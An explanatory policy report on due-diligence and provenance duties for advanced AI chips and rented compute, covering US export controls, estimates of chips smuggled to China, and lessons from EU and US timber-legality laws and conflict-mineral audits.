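# Due-diligence duties and provenance papers for advanced AI chips and cloud compute

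## AI chips, diversion and the idea of a due-diligence duty

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Since October 2022 companies have needed a US licence to send the most powerful ones to China, and the US government refuses licences for most of these chip models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, applies the restriction through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Chips still reach prohibited buyers through diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorisation does not allow.

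A government can police AI chips itself, and can also require the companies that handle them to do part of the work, as timber import laws do with the firms that first bring wood into a market. Whether such a duty could work for chips depends on how they travel, because it has to fall on someone who holds the chips or the contract while checks can still stop a sale.

### From the designer to the cloud customer

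Nvidia designs the H100, the chip that analysts use as their unit of account, but owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes most of Nvidia's chips and also packages them, which means mounting the bare silicon on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Some designers give the packaging to separate companies called OSATs, short for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". The chip may then make more than one trip for testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds it into a machine, commonly with seven others. A distributor may buy the machine and resell it. An importer clears it through customs, a data-centre operator installs it, and a cloud tenant rents time on it, often without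 knowing which chip they are using.

BIS defines an *export* as a shipment out of the United States, a *reexport* as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* as a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. Shipping an H100 from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is a reexport. US law applies even though the chip never enters the United States, because TSMC makes it with American technology. If the Malaysian buyer then sells the server containing the chip to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. It can also need a licence, but customs officers don't see it because the server crosses no border.

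Diversion can start at any of these handovers:

- **Foundry and packager.** A front company can order chips on behalf of a firm that could not order them itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checking procedures for foundries and OSATs.
- **Testing.** C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that works from trade and company records, traced restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants gave a plausible reason for the trip, and then on to Hong Kong.
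- **Server maker and distributor.** American prosecutors allege that Supermicro staff sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that passed many of them to China.
- **Importer.** Authorities in Taiwan accuse a group of declaring Japan as the destination of servers that were on their way to China.
- **Data centre.** An operator can install servers, show them to an inspector and ship them out the following month.

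Smugglers also combine these tactics, for example by ordering through a shell company and shipping under a forged waybill. For this reason, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect. No single firm sees the whole route. Nvidia knows which server maker bought its chips, the server maker knows its own customer, and only the data-centre operator knows who logs in.

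### Renting a chip instead of moving it

A Chinese company can use an export-controlled chip without bringing it into China. It can rent capacity in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, upload its code and data, and receive the finished model or the model's answers over the network.

Renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies looked lawful for several years. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that included computing sold as a service. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top chip importers, partly to serve Chinese tenants. BIS now says the 2023 wording always covered rental. Its Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres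 that rent large amounts of capacity to Chinese companies.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, may have both rented chips to Chinese firms and diverted them to China. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and American officials suspect that it also shipped some of them into China. Megaspeed categorically denies the smuggling. An inspector who counts servers can in principle discover diversion, because the diverted chips are missing from their documented location. Rented chips stay where the papers say they are, so someone has to look at the operator's customers to find out whether a Chinese company is using them.

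### Measuring computing power

BIS decides which chips to control largely by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the step that AI models repeat many times, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

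Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, not counting a higher figure that relies on skipping zeros. Nvidia counts each multiplication and addition separately, so the chip performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The result is the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) provides a rough check, equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each.

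The main threshold, which BIS set in October 2023, is a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that, and its predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of 4,992. Buyers could get round this limit by wiring together many small chips, so BIS also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon, a ratio known as "performance density" (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). A data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of its chips. The Remote Access Rule applies above an aggregate of 12 million, which is about 758 H100s.

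### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The fullest public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 at 8-bit precision, so an A100 counts for about a third and a B200 for more than two. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

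Smugglers have to divert a chip from a lawful supply chain and then sell it in China. Epoch therefore estimated smuggling at both stages and compared the estimates.

To estimate diversion, its analysts listed alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths. The analysts reduced the total to allow for allegations that may be false or inflated (the model counts Megaspeed as anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips), then scaled it up to include smuggling that never becomes known. They guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes known, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this guess, since each known chip represents ten smuggled chips at 10% but only 1.25 at 80%. A simulation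 that repeatedly drew each uncertain number at random gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and allowed for buyers who bypass dealers. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 chips, with a wider range.

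Epoch then averaged the two sets of draws, giving more weight to the diversion side. Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the range, so some of the apparent precision comes from the averaging itself. Some chips probably also appear in both bodies of evidence.

The older estimate of about 140,000 chips comes from CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its authors, Grunewald and Tim Fist, drew on press reports and on 132 listings that they found in three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the authors thought the data patchy and probably unreliable. The distance from 140,000 to 660,000 looks like a large disagreement and mostly isn't one. CNAS counted chips, for 2024 alone, whereas Epoch's headline covers two years and gives extra weight to powerful models. Epoch's own comparison, which also takes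 in an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts them on the same footing (90% ranges in brackets):

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

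The agreement between CNAS, Epoch and ChinaTalk is weaker support than it appears, because Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. National trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

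SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model, a range entirely above Epoch's upper bound. But SemiAnalysis has published no chip count, and the conversion may well be too high because it ignores the power that the rest of a server draws. At the other extreme, C4ADS could identify only 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. A total in the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025 seems likely, but a more exact estimate would require guessing how many chips investigators have missed.

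Nvidia used to deny that AI chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg in May 2025. Fortune reported his reasons, which were that the latest systems weigh nearly two tons and that customers know the rules and monitor themselves. Weight does make a server hard to hide, but in the big alleged schemes the servers were shipped openly as freight, with false papers. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case date $510 million of deliveries to China to April and May 2025, around the time Huang was speaking. This shows how little a seller can infer from customers' promises to monitor themselves. It does not show that Huang knew of the deliveries, and when he resigned in November 2026, Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) noted that neither he nor Nvidia stood accused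 of such wrongdoing.

### A legal duty to ask

A due-diligence duty turns that self-monitoring into a legal obligation. The law requires a private firm to gather information about the goods and the buyer, assess the risk that something is illegal, and either reduce that risk or refuse the deal. The firm must also keep the licences, invoices, customs entries, certificates and declarations that support its judgement, which make up the documentary provenance of the goods. The firm makes the decision that an official would make before shipment under a licensing system, and answers for it afterwards. Timber law puts the main burden on the first placer, the firm that first makes a product available on a given market. A legislature can impose such a duty instead of a licence requirement, where officials could never inspect every consignment, or alongside one, as American chip controls have done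 so far. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register ties certain licences for China to "know your customer" checks by the recipient, meaning checks on who its customers are and what they intend. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the Remote Access Rule, BIS expects an exporter to obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before it ships.

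## How the timber import laws work and what they achieved

Timber importers in the European Union have had a due-diligence duty since the EU Timber Regulation began to apply on 3 March 2013 (European Commission, *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 995/2010*, 2016). The EU cannot police forests in Russia or Myanmar, and customs officers cannot tell by looking at an oak plank whether it came from a legally felled tree. EU law therefore regulates the first sale inside the EU and requires the seller to find out how the timber was harvested.

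### The EU Timber Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2010) starts by banning anyone from placing illegally harvested timber, or products made from it, on the EU market. Legality depends on the law of the country where the tree grew, in areas from harvesting rights to customs, rather than on an EU forestry standard. An importer of Russian oak, for example, has to comply with Russian law.

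A ban alone would be hard to enforce, because an authority would have to prove a breach of foreign law for each load. The regulation therefore also imposes a duty of due diligence on the "operator", the person or company that first places the wood on the EU market. The operator is normally an importer or, for wood grown in the EU, a forest owner. A German furniture maker that buys planks from a Dutch importer is not an operator, because the importer has already placed the planks on the market.

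The operator must first collect the type of product, the tree species, the country of harvest, the quantity, the names of the supplier and the buyer, and documents that indicate compliance with the law of the country of harvest. Where relevant, it must also collect the region and the concession, the area in which a company holds the right to log.

Next it assesses the risk that the wood is illegal. The regulation's list of risk factors includes how common illegal logging is for that species and in that place, armed conflict, UN or EU sanctions, and the complexity of the supply chain. Certification by an independent body is evidence that the wood is legal, but it isn't enough on its own.

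If the risk is more than negligible, the operator has to reduce it. It can ask for more documents or have a third party verify the ones it has. The regulation does not define "negligible", which later caused much of the trouble in court.

Firms further down the chain, which the regulation calls traders, have a much lighter duty. They must record who sold them the timber and which traders they sold it to, keep those records for at least five years, and show them to inspectors on request. An inspector who doubts the origin of a table in a shop can follow the records back, one sale at a time, to the operator that was required to check the timber.

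Each member state names an authority to inspect operators. Inspectors examine an operator's due-diligence system and records, and can carry out spot checks. They can seize timber, stop its sale or order the operator to correct its system. The regulation requires inspectors to plan their work according to risk but sets no minimum number of inspections. It leaves the size of penalties to the member states.

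#### Bought-in systems and accepted licences

A small importer that lacks the staff to design a due-diligence system can use one from a monitoring organisation, a private body that the European Commission has recognised for the purpose. The organisation maintains the system, checks that its clients use it properly, and must notify the authorities of significant or repeated failures. To gain recognition, it must have a legal base in the EU, suitable expertise and no conflict of interest. Some monitoring organisations work for profit, and authorities inspect them about every two years, according to an online guide to the law, *EU Timber Regulation (EUTR)*. The conflict-of-interest rule is important because a body that earns its income from importers may be slow to report them.

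An operator can skip most of the due-diligence work if its timber comes with one of two official licences. The first is a licence under the EU's Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) programme. To issue these, a timber-exporting country negotiates a Voluntary Partnership Agreement with the EU, builds a system that checks legality from the forest to the port, and then licenses its shipments. The second is a permit under CITES, the international convention on trade in endangered species. EU law treats timber that complies with either scheme as legally harvested. Importers therefore don't have to repeat the exporting government's checks, but the EU relies on that government to do them well.

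### The Lacey Act

The US Congress passed the Lacey Act in 1900 to stop trafficking in wildlife and extended it to timber and other plants in 2008. The Act makes it an offence to import, sell or buy wood taken in breach of a foreign law that protects plants or regulates their harvest. It applies to every firm that handles the wood, not only the importer. Importers of many wood products must also declare the species' scientific name, country of harvest, quantity and value.

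Penalties depend on what the company knew. Importing wood it knows to be illegal is a felony. If it did not know, but would have known had it exercised "due care", the offence is a misdemeanour. The government can confiscate the wood even if the importer had no reason to suspect it was illegal.

Congress did not define due care. Courts ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same circumstances, so a flooring chain with its own compliance department has to do more than a carpenter. The EU, by contrast, prescribes the steps. The guide *EU Timber Regulation (EUTR)* notes that American law also differs in accepting no third-party licence as proof of legality. An importer can therefore lose its cargo even if all its foreign permits are in order.

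The two laws also require different evidence. An American prosecutor has to show that somebody broke a foreign law when taking the wood, which can mean tracing it through a Chinese factory to a Russian forest. A European inspector can act against an importer for careless checking without proving that any wood was illegally logged. This should make the European law much easier to enforce, but authorities struggled to persuade judges that an importer's checks were inadequate.

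### What the evaluations found

The fullest evidence on results comes from the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check on Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2021). It reports an estimate that the Timber Regulation may have reduced EU imports of illegally harvested timber by 12% to 29%. The analysts used difference-in-differences with two control groups. They took the change in the imports that the law should affect, subtracted the change in each control group over the same years, and attributed the remainder to the law.

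The Commission also found no significant effect on the volume of timber arriving from high-risk sources. Exports from Ukraine, Myanmar and Belarus, all countries with known illegal logging, grew.

Both findings can be true, even though they look contradictory. Suppose suspect imports would have grown from 100 shiploads to 130 without the law. If the law reduced them by 20%, they would still have grown, to 104. Nobody observes illegal imports directly, and the method works only if the control group shows what would have happened without the law. The regulation probably did reduce illegal imports somewhat, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim. There is also no sign in the evidence that the law reduced illegal logging worldwide, since wood that Europe refuses can be sold elsewhere.

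The fitness check traced the weak results to several causes. Operators found it hard to verify what suppliers told them, and poor governance in exporting countries made the documents meant to prove legality less reliable. "Negligible risk" was subjective, so importers, inspectors and judges could interpret it differently. Authorities found it difficult to challenge poor due diligence in court and became reluctant to sue. They also could not ban a particular high-risk source outright. The Commission had published overviews of risky countries, but the regulation did not refer to them, so courts might not have accepted them as evidence.

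The number of inspections and the size of penalties varied greatly between EU member states. Some importers responded by bringing risky products in through countries with weaker enforcement. Goods move freely within the EU once an operator has placed them on the market, so a lenient authority in one state weakened the law in all of them.

Penalties were mostly small, and a fine of a few thousand euros is a minor expense for a firm that trades in tropical hardwood. According to *EU Timber Regulation (EUTR)*, potential fines across the 30 jurisdictions that apply the law start at €50 and have no defined upper limit. Authorities began in 2013 with orders to correct faults, and the first reported sanctions, from 2016, were around €2,000. In 2017 the furniture retailer Lombok was fined £5,000, the first fine for a British business under the regulation. The highest reported penalties were €80,000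 and, in one case, €20,000 per cubic metre of wood.

The licensing scheme did worse. The European Commission's *Fitness Check on Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2021), the full study behind the summary, lists fifteen countries that had ratified or concluded partnership agreements or were still negotiating them. After more than fifteen years, only Indonesia was issuing licences. Licensed products made up 3% of EU timber imports in 2018, and all fifteen countries supplied only 9%. The Indonesian system broadly worked as intended, so the scheme failed mainly because it covered too little of the trade. Negotiations were slow, corruption remained common in many of the countries, and several large exporters never wanted an agreement.

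### Three cases and what the papers proved

#### Lumber Liquidators

Lumber Liquidators, an American flooring retailer, bought oak flooring from Chinese factories that used timber from the Russian Far East. Its staff knew that the risk of illegal logging there was high. In 2013 federal agents searched the company's offices, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published an undercover investigation of one of the retailer's Chinese suppliers.

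The most telling evidence came from adding up the shipments imported under a single permit. A Russian harvesting permit allows a set volume of oak to be cut from a set area, and the company's imports under one permit came to more than nine times that volume. Each shipment could look legal if an inspector examined it separately, but the total showed that most of the oak could not have come from the permitted area.

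The company had also given false species or countries of harvest for some imports and failed to act on warning signs its own staff had identified. In October 2015 it agreed to plead guilty to one felony count of importing goods through false statements and four misdemeanours under the Lacey Act. Its fines, forfeitures and other payments came to $13.15 million, more than a hundred times the €80,000 fine reported under the Timber Regulation.

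The permit proved that someone had the right to cut a certain amount of oak in a certain place. It did not link that right to the flooring in the container, and a supplier could reuse the permit as long as no one kept a running total.

#### Almtra Nordic

Almtra Nordic, a Swedish company, imported teak from Myanmar and relied on a certificate from the Myanmar Forest Products Merchants' Federation to show that the harvest was legal. Swedish administrative courts ruled in 2016 that the certificate was not adequate proof, according to *EU Timber Regulation (EUTR)*, and the company was fined 17,000 kronor, about $1,700.

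The courts did not need to find that the teak was stolen. The certificate showed that an organisation in Myanmar had vouched for the shipment, but not how the organisation knew or whether anyone could trace the logs to a lawful felling site. The Timber Regulation requires the importer to judge the risk itself, and a formal document from a country with widespread illegal logging and weak governance cannot replace that judgement.

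The ruling set a demanding standard, but the fine was tiny and other member states were slow to follow. Teak traders allegedly moved their shipments to EU countries with weaker enforcement. Wood can therefore still enter the common market through one country after a court in another has rejected its documents.

#### The *Yacu Kallpa*

The cargo ship *Yacu Kallpa* carried timber from Iquitos, in the Peruvian Amazon, to Mexico and Houston. Peruvian logging plans list individual trees by species and location. Once officials approve a plan, the logger can get transport permits for the volume of wood those trees should yield, and the permits accompany the wood to the port.

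Peru also had an independent forest inspectorate, OSINFOR, whose staff took the approved plans into the forest and looked for the listed trees. At many of the recorded locations they found no tree and no stump. At others the tree was still standing, although the papers recorded it as cut and sold. Loggers had used imaginary or uncut trees to obtain permits, and then used the permits for wood from elsewhere, such as indigenous land or protected areas.

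The inspectors traced the papers for one 2015 cargo back to the forest and found that more than 90% of the wood came from illegal sources. American customs officers stopped timber from the ship at Houston that September. The US government later barred imports from one of the exporters, La Oroza. In 2021 an American importer, Global Plywood and Lumber Trading, admitted failing to exercise due care and agreed to pay a $5,000 fine and $200,000 in restitution to Peru.

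These papers were stronger than the Swedish importer's certificate because government officials had issued them, the volumes added up, and each permit matched an approved plan. A careful importer in Houston could have read the whole file without finding an error. The papers proved that an official had approved a list of trees, but only a visit to the forest could show whether the trees existed. Such visits need inspectors who can report unwelcome results. Peru's government dismissed the head of OSINFOR in January 2016, while the dispute over the ship continued.

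### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Timber Regulation in November 2021, alongside the fitness check. The European Union adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), or the Deforestation Regulation, which covers wood and six farm commodities: cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. It keeps the three steps of information, risk assessment and mitigation, as well as the requirement to comply with the producer country's law. It adds a requirement that products be "deforestation-free", meaning that they do not come from land cleared after 31 December 2020.

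The most important new evidence is location. A second guide from the same website, *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*, explains that the operator must supply the geographic coordinates of every plot where the commodity grew. Under the Timber Regulation, an importer could often give only the country of harvest. With coordinates, an inspector can compare satellite images of the plot from different years and see whether forest has disappeared, without relying on the supplier's documents. Satellite images cannot show whether a logger held a valid permit, or whether the wood in a container came from the declared plot. If inspectors doubt the wood's origin, they can use chemical or DNA tests.

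Before they sell a product, operators must also file a due diligence statement in an EU database, accepting responsibility for the product's compliance. The database returns a reference number, which the importer gives to customs. Under the old law, an inspector usually saw an importer's assessment only after asking for it. Now the authorities have a record of every declared consignment in advance, and customs officers must hold any product the authorities have marked for inspection.

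A FLEGT licence still counts as proof of legal harvest but not as proof that the land is deforestation-free. Certification can inform the risk assessment but cannot replace it.

#### Risk classes and inspections

The Commission sorts producer countries into low, standard and high risk. Its first list, in May 2025, classed only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high risk. The class determines the minimum share of firms that authorities must inspect each year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), which amended the law in December 2025, sets this minimum at 1% of operators and larger downstream firms that handle goods from low-risk countries, 3% for standard risk and 9% for high risk. For high-risk countries, inspections must also cover 9% of the quantity of each product.

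These are the fixed minimums that the Timber Regulation lacked, but they are low. If authorities chose firms at random, a company dealing with low-risk countries would expect an inspection once in a hundred years, and one dealing with high-risk countries about once in eleven. Authorities must choose by risk, so suspicious firms should face far more inspections and others even fewer, which makes the quality of the risk information very important.

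A country's risk class can be misleading. Romania is classed as low-risk, yet it has one of the best-documented records of large-scale illegal logging in the EU. The EUDR Community of Practice's *Case Study 3* (2026), which summarizes discussions in a forum that includes enforcement authorities, warns that the class does not establish whether a particular consignment is legal. Operators in low-risk countries may skip the formal risk assessment and mitigation, but they still need evidence of legality.

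The forum also discussed Romania's national timber-tracking system, introduced by the government to combat illegal logging. The system can confirm that someone registered a volume of wood and its movement, but not that the harvest was lawful. Participants described cases in which illegal timber was mixed with legal timber after entering the tracking chain. They advised combining the system with site visits, outside reports and satellite monitoring. Peru's permits had the same weakness because they also recorded what loggers had declared.

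The maximum fine for a company must be at least 4% of its annual turnover in the EU, and higher where necessary to exceed what the company gained. Ireland's draft law would allow imprisonment and fines of up to €10 million or 4% of turnover, according to *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm Matheson. If courts use these powers, breaking the law will become much more expensive than it was under the Timber Regulation. But national authorities and judges were reluctant to impose fines before, and a higher maximum does not by itself change that.

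#### The changes of December 2025

The Deforestation Regulation originally also placed due-diligence duties on large firms later in the supply chain. The amending regulation removed most of these duties, partly because officials now expected far more database traffic than they had planned for. Only the operator that first places a product on the market or exports it now files a due diligence statement. A firm that turns imported planks into furniture is a "downstream operator" and no longer has to file a statement or confirm that someone did the checks.

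The first downstream firm or trader keeps the statement's reference number. Firms further down the chain record only their suppliers and business customers, though the larger ones must also register in the database. If a large downstream firm receives a substantiated concern (a reasoned complaint backed by verifiable evidence), it must verify that due diligence was exercised and may not sell until it finds the risk negligible.

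This avoids making several firms repeat the same checks on the same timber, and gives authorities one firm to hold responsible. But the EUDR Community of Practice reports that a downstream firm generally receives a reference number without the full supply-chain and location data behind it. After a factory has mixed fibre from many forests, tracing a complaint to its source may be practically impossible. If the firm that first put the product on the market makes a mistake, later firms don't routinely have the information to notice it.

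Very small producers in low-risk countries also got lighter rules. A small forest owner who sells their own timber files a single simplified declaration and can give a postal address instead of coordinates. Participants in the Romanian case study disagreed about when the owner must update that declaration, which matters for loggers who move to new plots every year.

The EU has postponed the law twice, moving the start of the main duties from the end of 2024 to 30 December 2026. Individuals and micro or small firms that existed by the end of 2024 have until 30 June 2027, except for products that the Timber Regulation already covered, so most timber importers get no extra time. The Timber Regulation ends on 30 December 2026, but it will still apply to wood produced before 29 June 2023 if an operator places it on the market by the end of 2029. An automatic link between customs systems and the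 database is not due until December 2029, and the Commission must complete its first general review by June 2030. Because the main duties do not apply yet, there is no evidence on whether coordinates, filed statements and fixed inspection rates work better than the old system.

### Conflict minerals and the smelter audit

Mineral supply chains can be checked at the smelter. Since 2010 American law has required listed companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have financed themselves from mines. The EU has imposed due diligence on importers of the same metals since 2021. A phone maker cannot visit thousands of mines, and ore from different mines can't be told apart once it has been smelted together. But only a few hundred smelters and refiners stand between the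 mines and the component makers, so the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, concentrates its audits there. Auditors examine how a smelter buys its ore and whether it holds adequate evidence of origin, and manufacturers around the world can rely on the result. Auditing smelters is much cheaper than checking every mine, but the auditors still depend on papers from the mines. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that tags meant for approved Congolese mines were being put on ore from other mines, which then entered the supply chain as if it were approved. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence that the American disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Violence could continue even if the audits identified the source of the ore correctly, since armed groups have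 other sources of income and other reasons to fight.

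## Deciding what makes a chip, or its use, legal

Both EU timber laws ban illegally produced wood, so both have to specify which laws the producer must have followed. The Timber Regulation lists five areas of law in the country of harvest: the right to harvest within officially recorded boundaries, payments for harvest rights and timber, environmental and forestry rules on the harvest, other people's rights over the land, and trade and customs law for the forest sector. It lists areas instead of statutes because statutes vary by country and change over time, according to the European Commission's *Guidance Document for the EU Timber Regulation* (2016).

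The list determines which papers an importer asks for. The Commission suggests a land title or a concession agreement as evidence of the right to harvest. Contracts, tax papers and official receipts can show that the logger paid. An approved harvest plan provides evidence about compliance with harvesting rules, a report on land claims does so for other people's rights, and an export licence or duty receipt does so for customs law. If the list left out other people's rights, an importer would not have to ask whether a village claimed the forest or keep any papers on the subject.

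Some countries issue no document for some rules, so the Commission also accepts contracts, company policies and certificates from independent bodies. The importer has to ask whether the papers agree with each other, what each one proves, what system of control lies behind it, and how likely it is that someone forged it or issued it unlawfully. The Commission warns that even official documents "cannot be considered reliable" where corruption is a real risk.

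### How far the timber lists reach

The Deforestation Regulation has a longer list, which WRI's *Unpacking the EU Deforestation Regulation’s Legal Production Requirement* reproduces. The list covers land use rights, environmental protection, forest rules, third parties' rights, labour rights, human rights under international law, the principle that indigenous peoples must consent in advance to projects on their land, and tax, anti-corruption, trade and customs rules.

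A longer list does not necessarily cover more. Under the EU's draft *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation free products* (2026), a law generally counts if it specifically affects the legal status of the land where the commodity grew, and can also count if its provisions are directly connected to the goal of stopping forest loss and damage. A general employment law that covers both plantations and offices would probably meet neither test. By contrast, in its advice *What determines whether timber is 'illegally harvested' or not*, Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that certifies forests, reads the shorter Timber Regulation list broadly enough to include breaches of tax, employment and safety law.

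The boundary remains uncertain. *The Interpretation of Articles 2(40) and 3(b) of Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (Forwood, 2025) is a legal opinion on the phrase "relevant legislation of the country of production", requested by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity. Preferred by Nature asked an expert whether importers must worry about a trading company that dodges taxes by mispricing wood, and she answered that there was "no clear line".

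A chip law would raise similar questions. For example, the legislature would have to decide whether a server is illegal if its importer undervalued it on a customs form to save tax. A test like the one for land in the draft EU guidance would help. Under such a test, a law would count only if it affects who may hold or use the chip, or where it may go.

### Seven categories for a chip

Chips fall into seven categories of legality under American export law and the law of their destination. The table gives the main paper for each, who issues it, and how someone outside the deal could confirm it.

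| Category | Paper | Issuer | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Statement of the export control number | Maker or exporter; BIS on request | Recalculate from published specifications |
| First export | BIS licence, or a record of why none was needed | BIS; exporter | Ask BIS |
| Each later reexport or transfer | Another licence or record | BIS; the firm passing the chip on | Ask BIS; trace the owners |
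| Parties and their ultimate parents | Registry extracts and ownership declarations | Company registries; the parties | Search registries and US restricted-party lists |
| End use | End-use statement; customer records | Buyer; data-centre operator | Visit the site; examine usage records |
| Import and customs law at the destination | Customs entry and any permit | Importer and customs; trade ministry | Ask the authorities |
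| Licence conditions | The licence, with the reports it requires | BIS; licence holder | Compare the reports with other records |

Classification is the easiest to confirm. An Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, identifies an entry on the US control list. Advanced chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Anyone with Nvidia's specifications can work out that an H100 exceeds the TPP limit. But a server may have a different number because of another feature, such as encryption. The entries for those numbers have paragraphs ending in ".z" for machines that also meet the AI-chip limits, so an importer who searches the invoice only for 3A090 or 4A090 could miss a controlled server. The paperwork also describes only a product model, so someone would still have to check that the crate contains that model.

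A foundry has a harder task, because it may be making a chip that nobody has yet packaged or sold. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. The Remote Access Rule removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers that are based in certain countries, including China, or have a parent company there. According to National Law Review, such a designer now generally needs BIS approval or authorisation. At the foundry stage, a chip's classification can depend on who designed it as well as on what it can do.

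A BIS licence proves that officials approved a specific transaction between named parties. Outsiders cannot look it up, because US law generally keeps licensing information confidential. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur who receives a copy has to ask the licence holder or BIS whether it is genuine and still valid.

When goods leave the United States, the exporter also files an electronic declaration with a code for the authorisation it is using. A code can become outdated. *New BIS License Types C76*, a notice to exporters, announced codes for two authorisations under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule that would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so either code on a new shipment would refer to an authorisation that no longer exists. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia has no American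 export declaration because it never leaves an American port.

Registry extracts usually name a company's shareholders, but someone else can control the company through a loan, a contract or a nominee who holds shares for them. Even an accurate extract therefore may not show who controls the company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the Remote Access Rule as requiring exporters to consider control as well as ownership.

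An end-use statement shows only what the buyer promised. The Remote Access Rule exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if someone files a report with BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A tenant could use chips to rank videos and later train a text model on them, and the report would not show the change.

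Even the permit requirements at the destination can be unclear to an outsider. *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025) describes a permit for exports, transhipments and transit, while *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* (Wong) reports that chips entering the country need one too.

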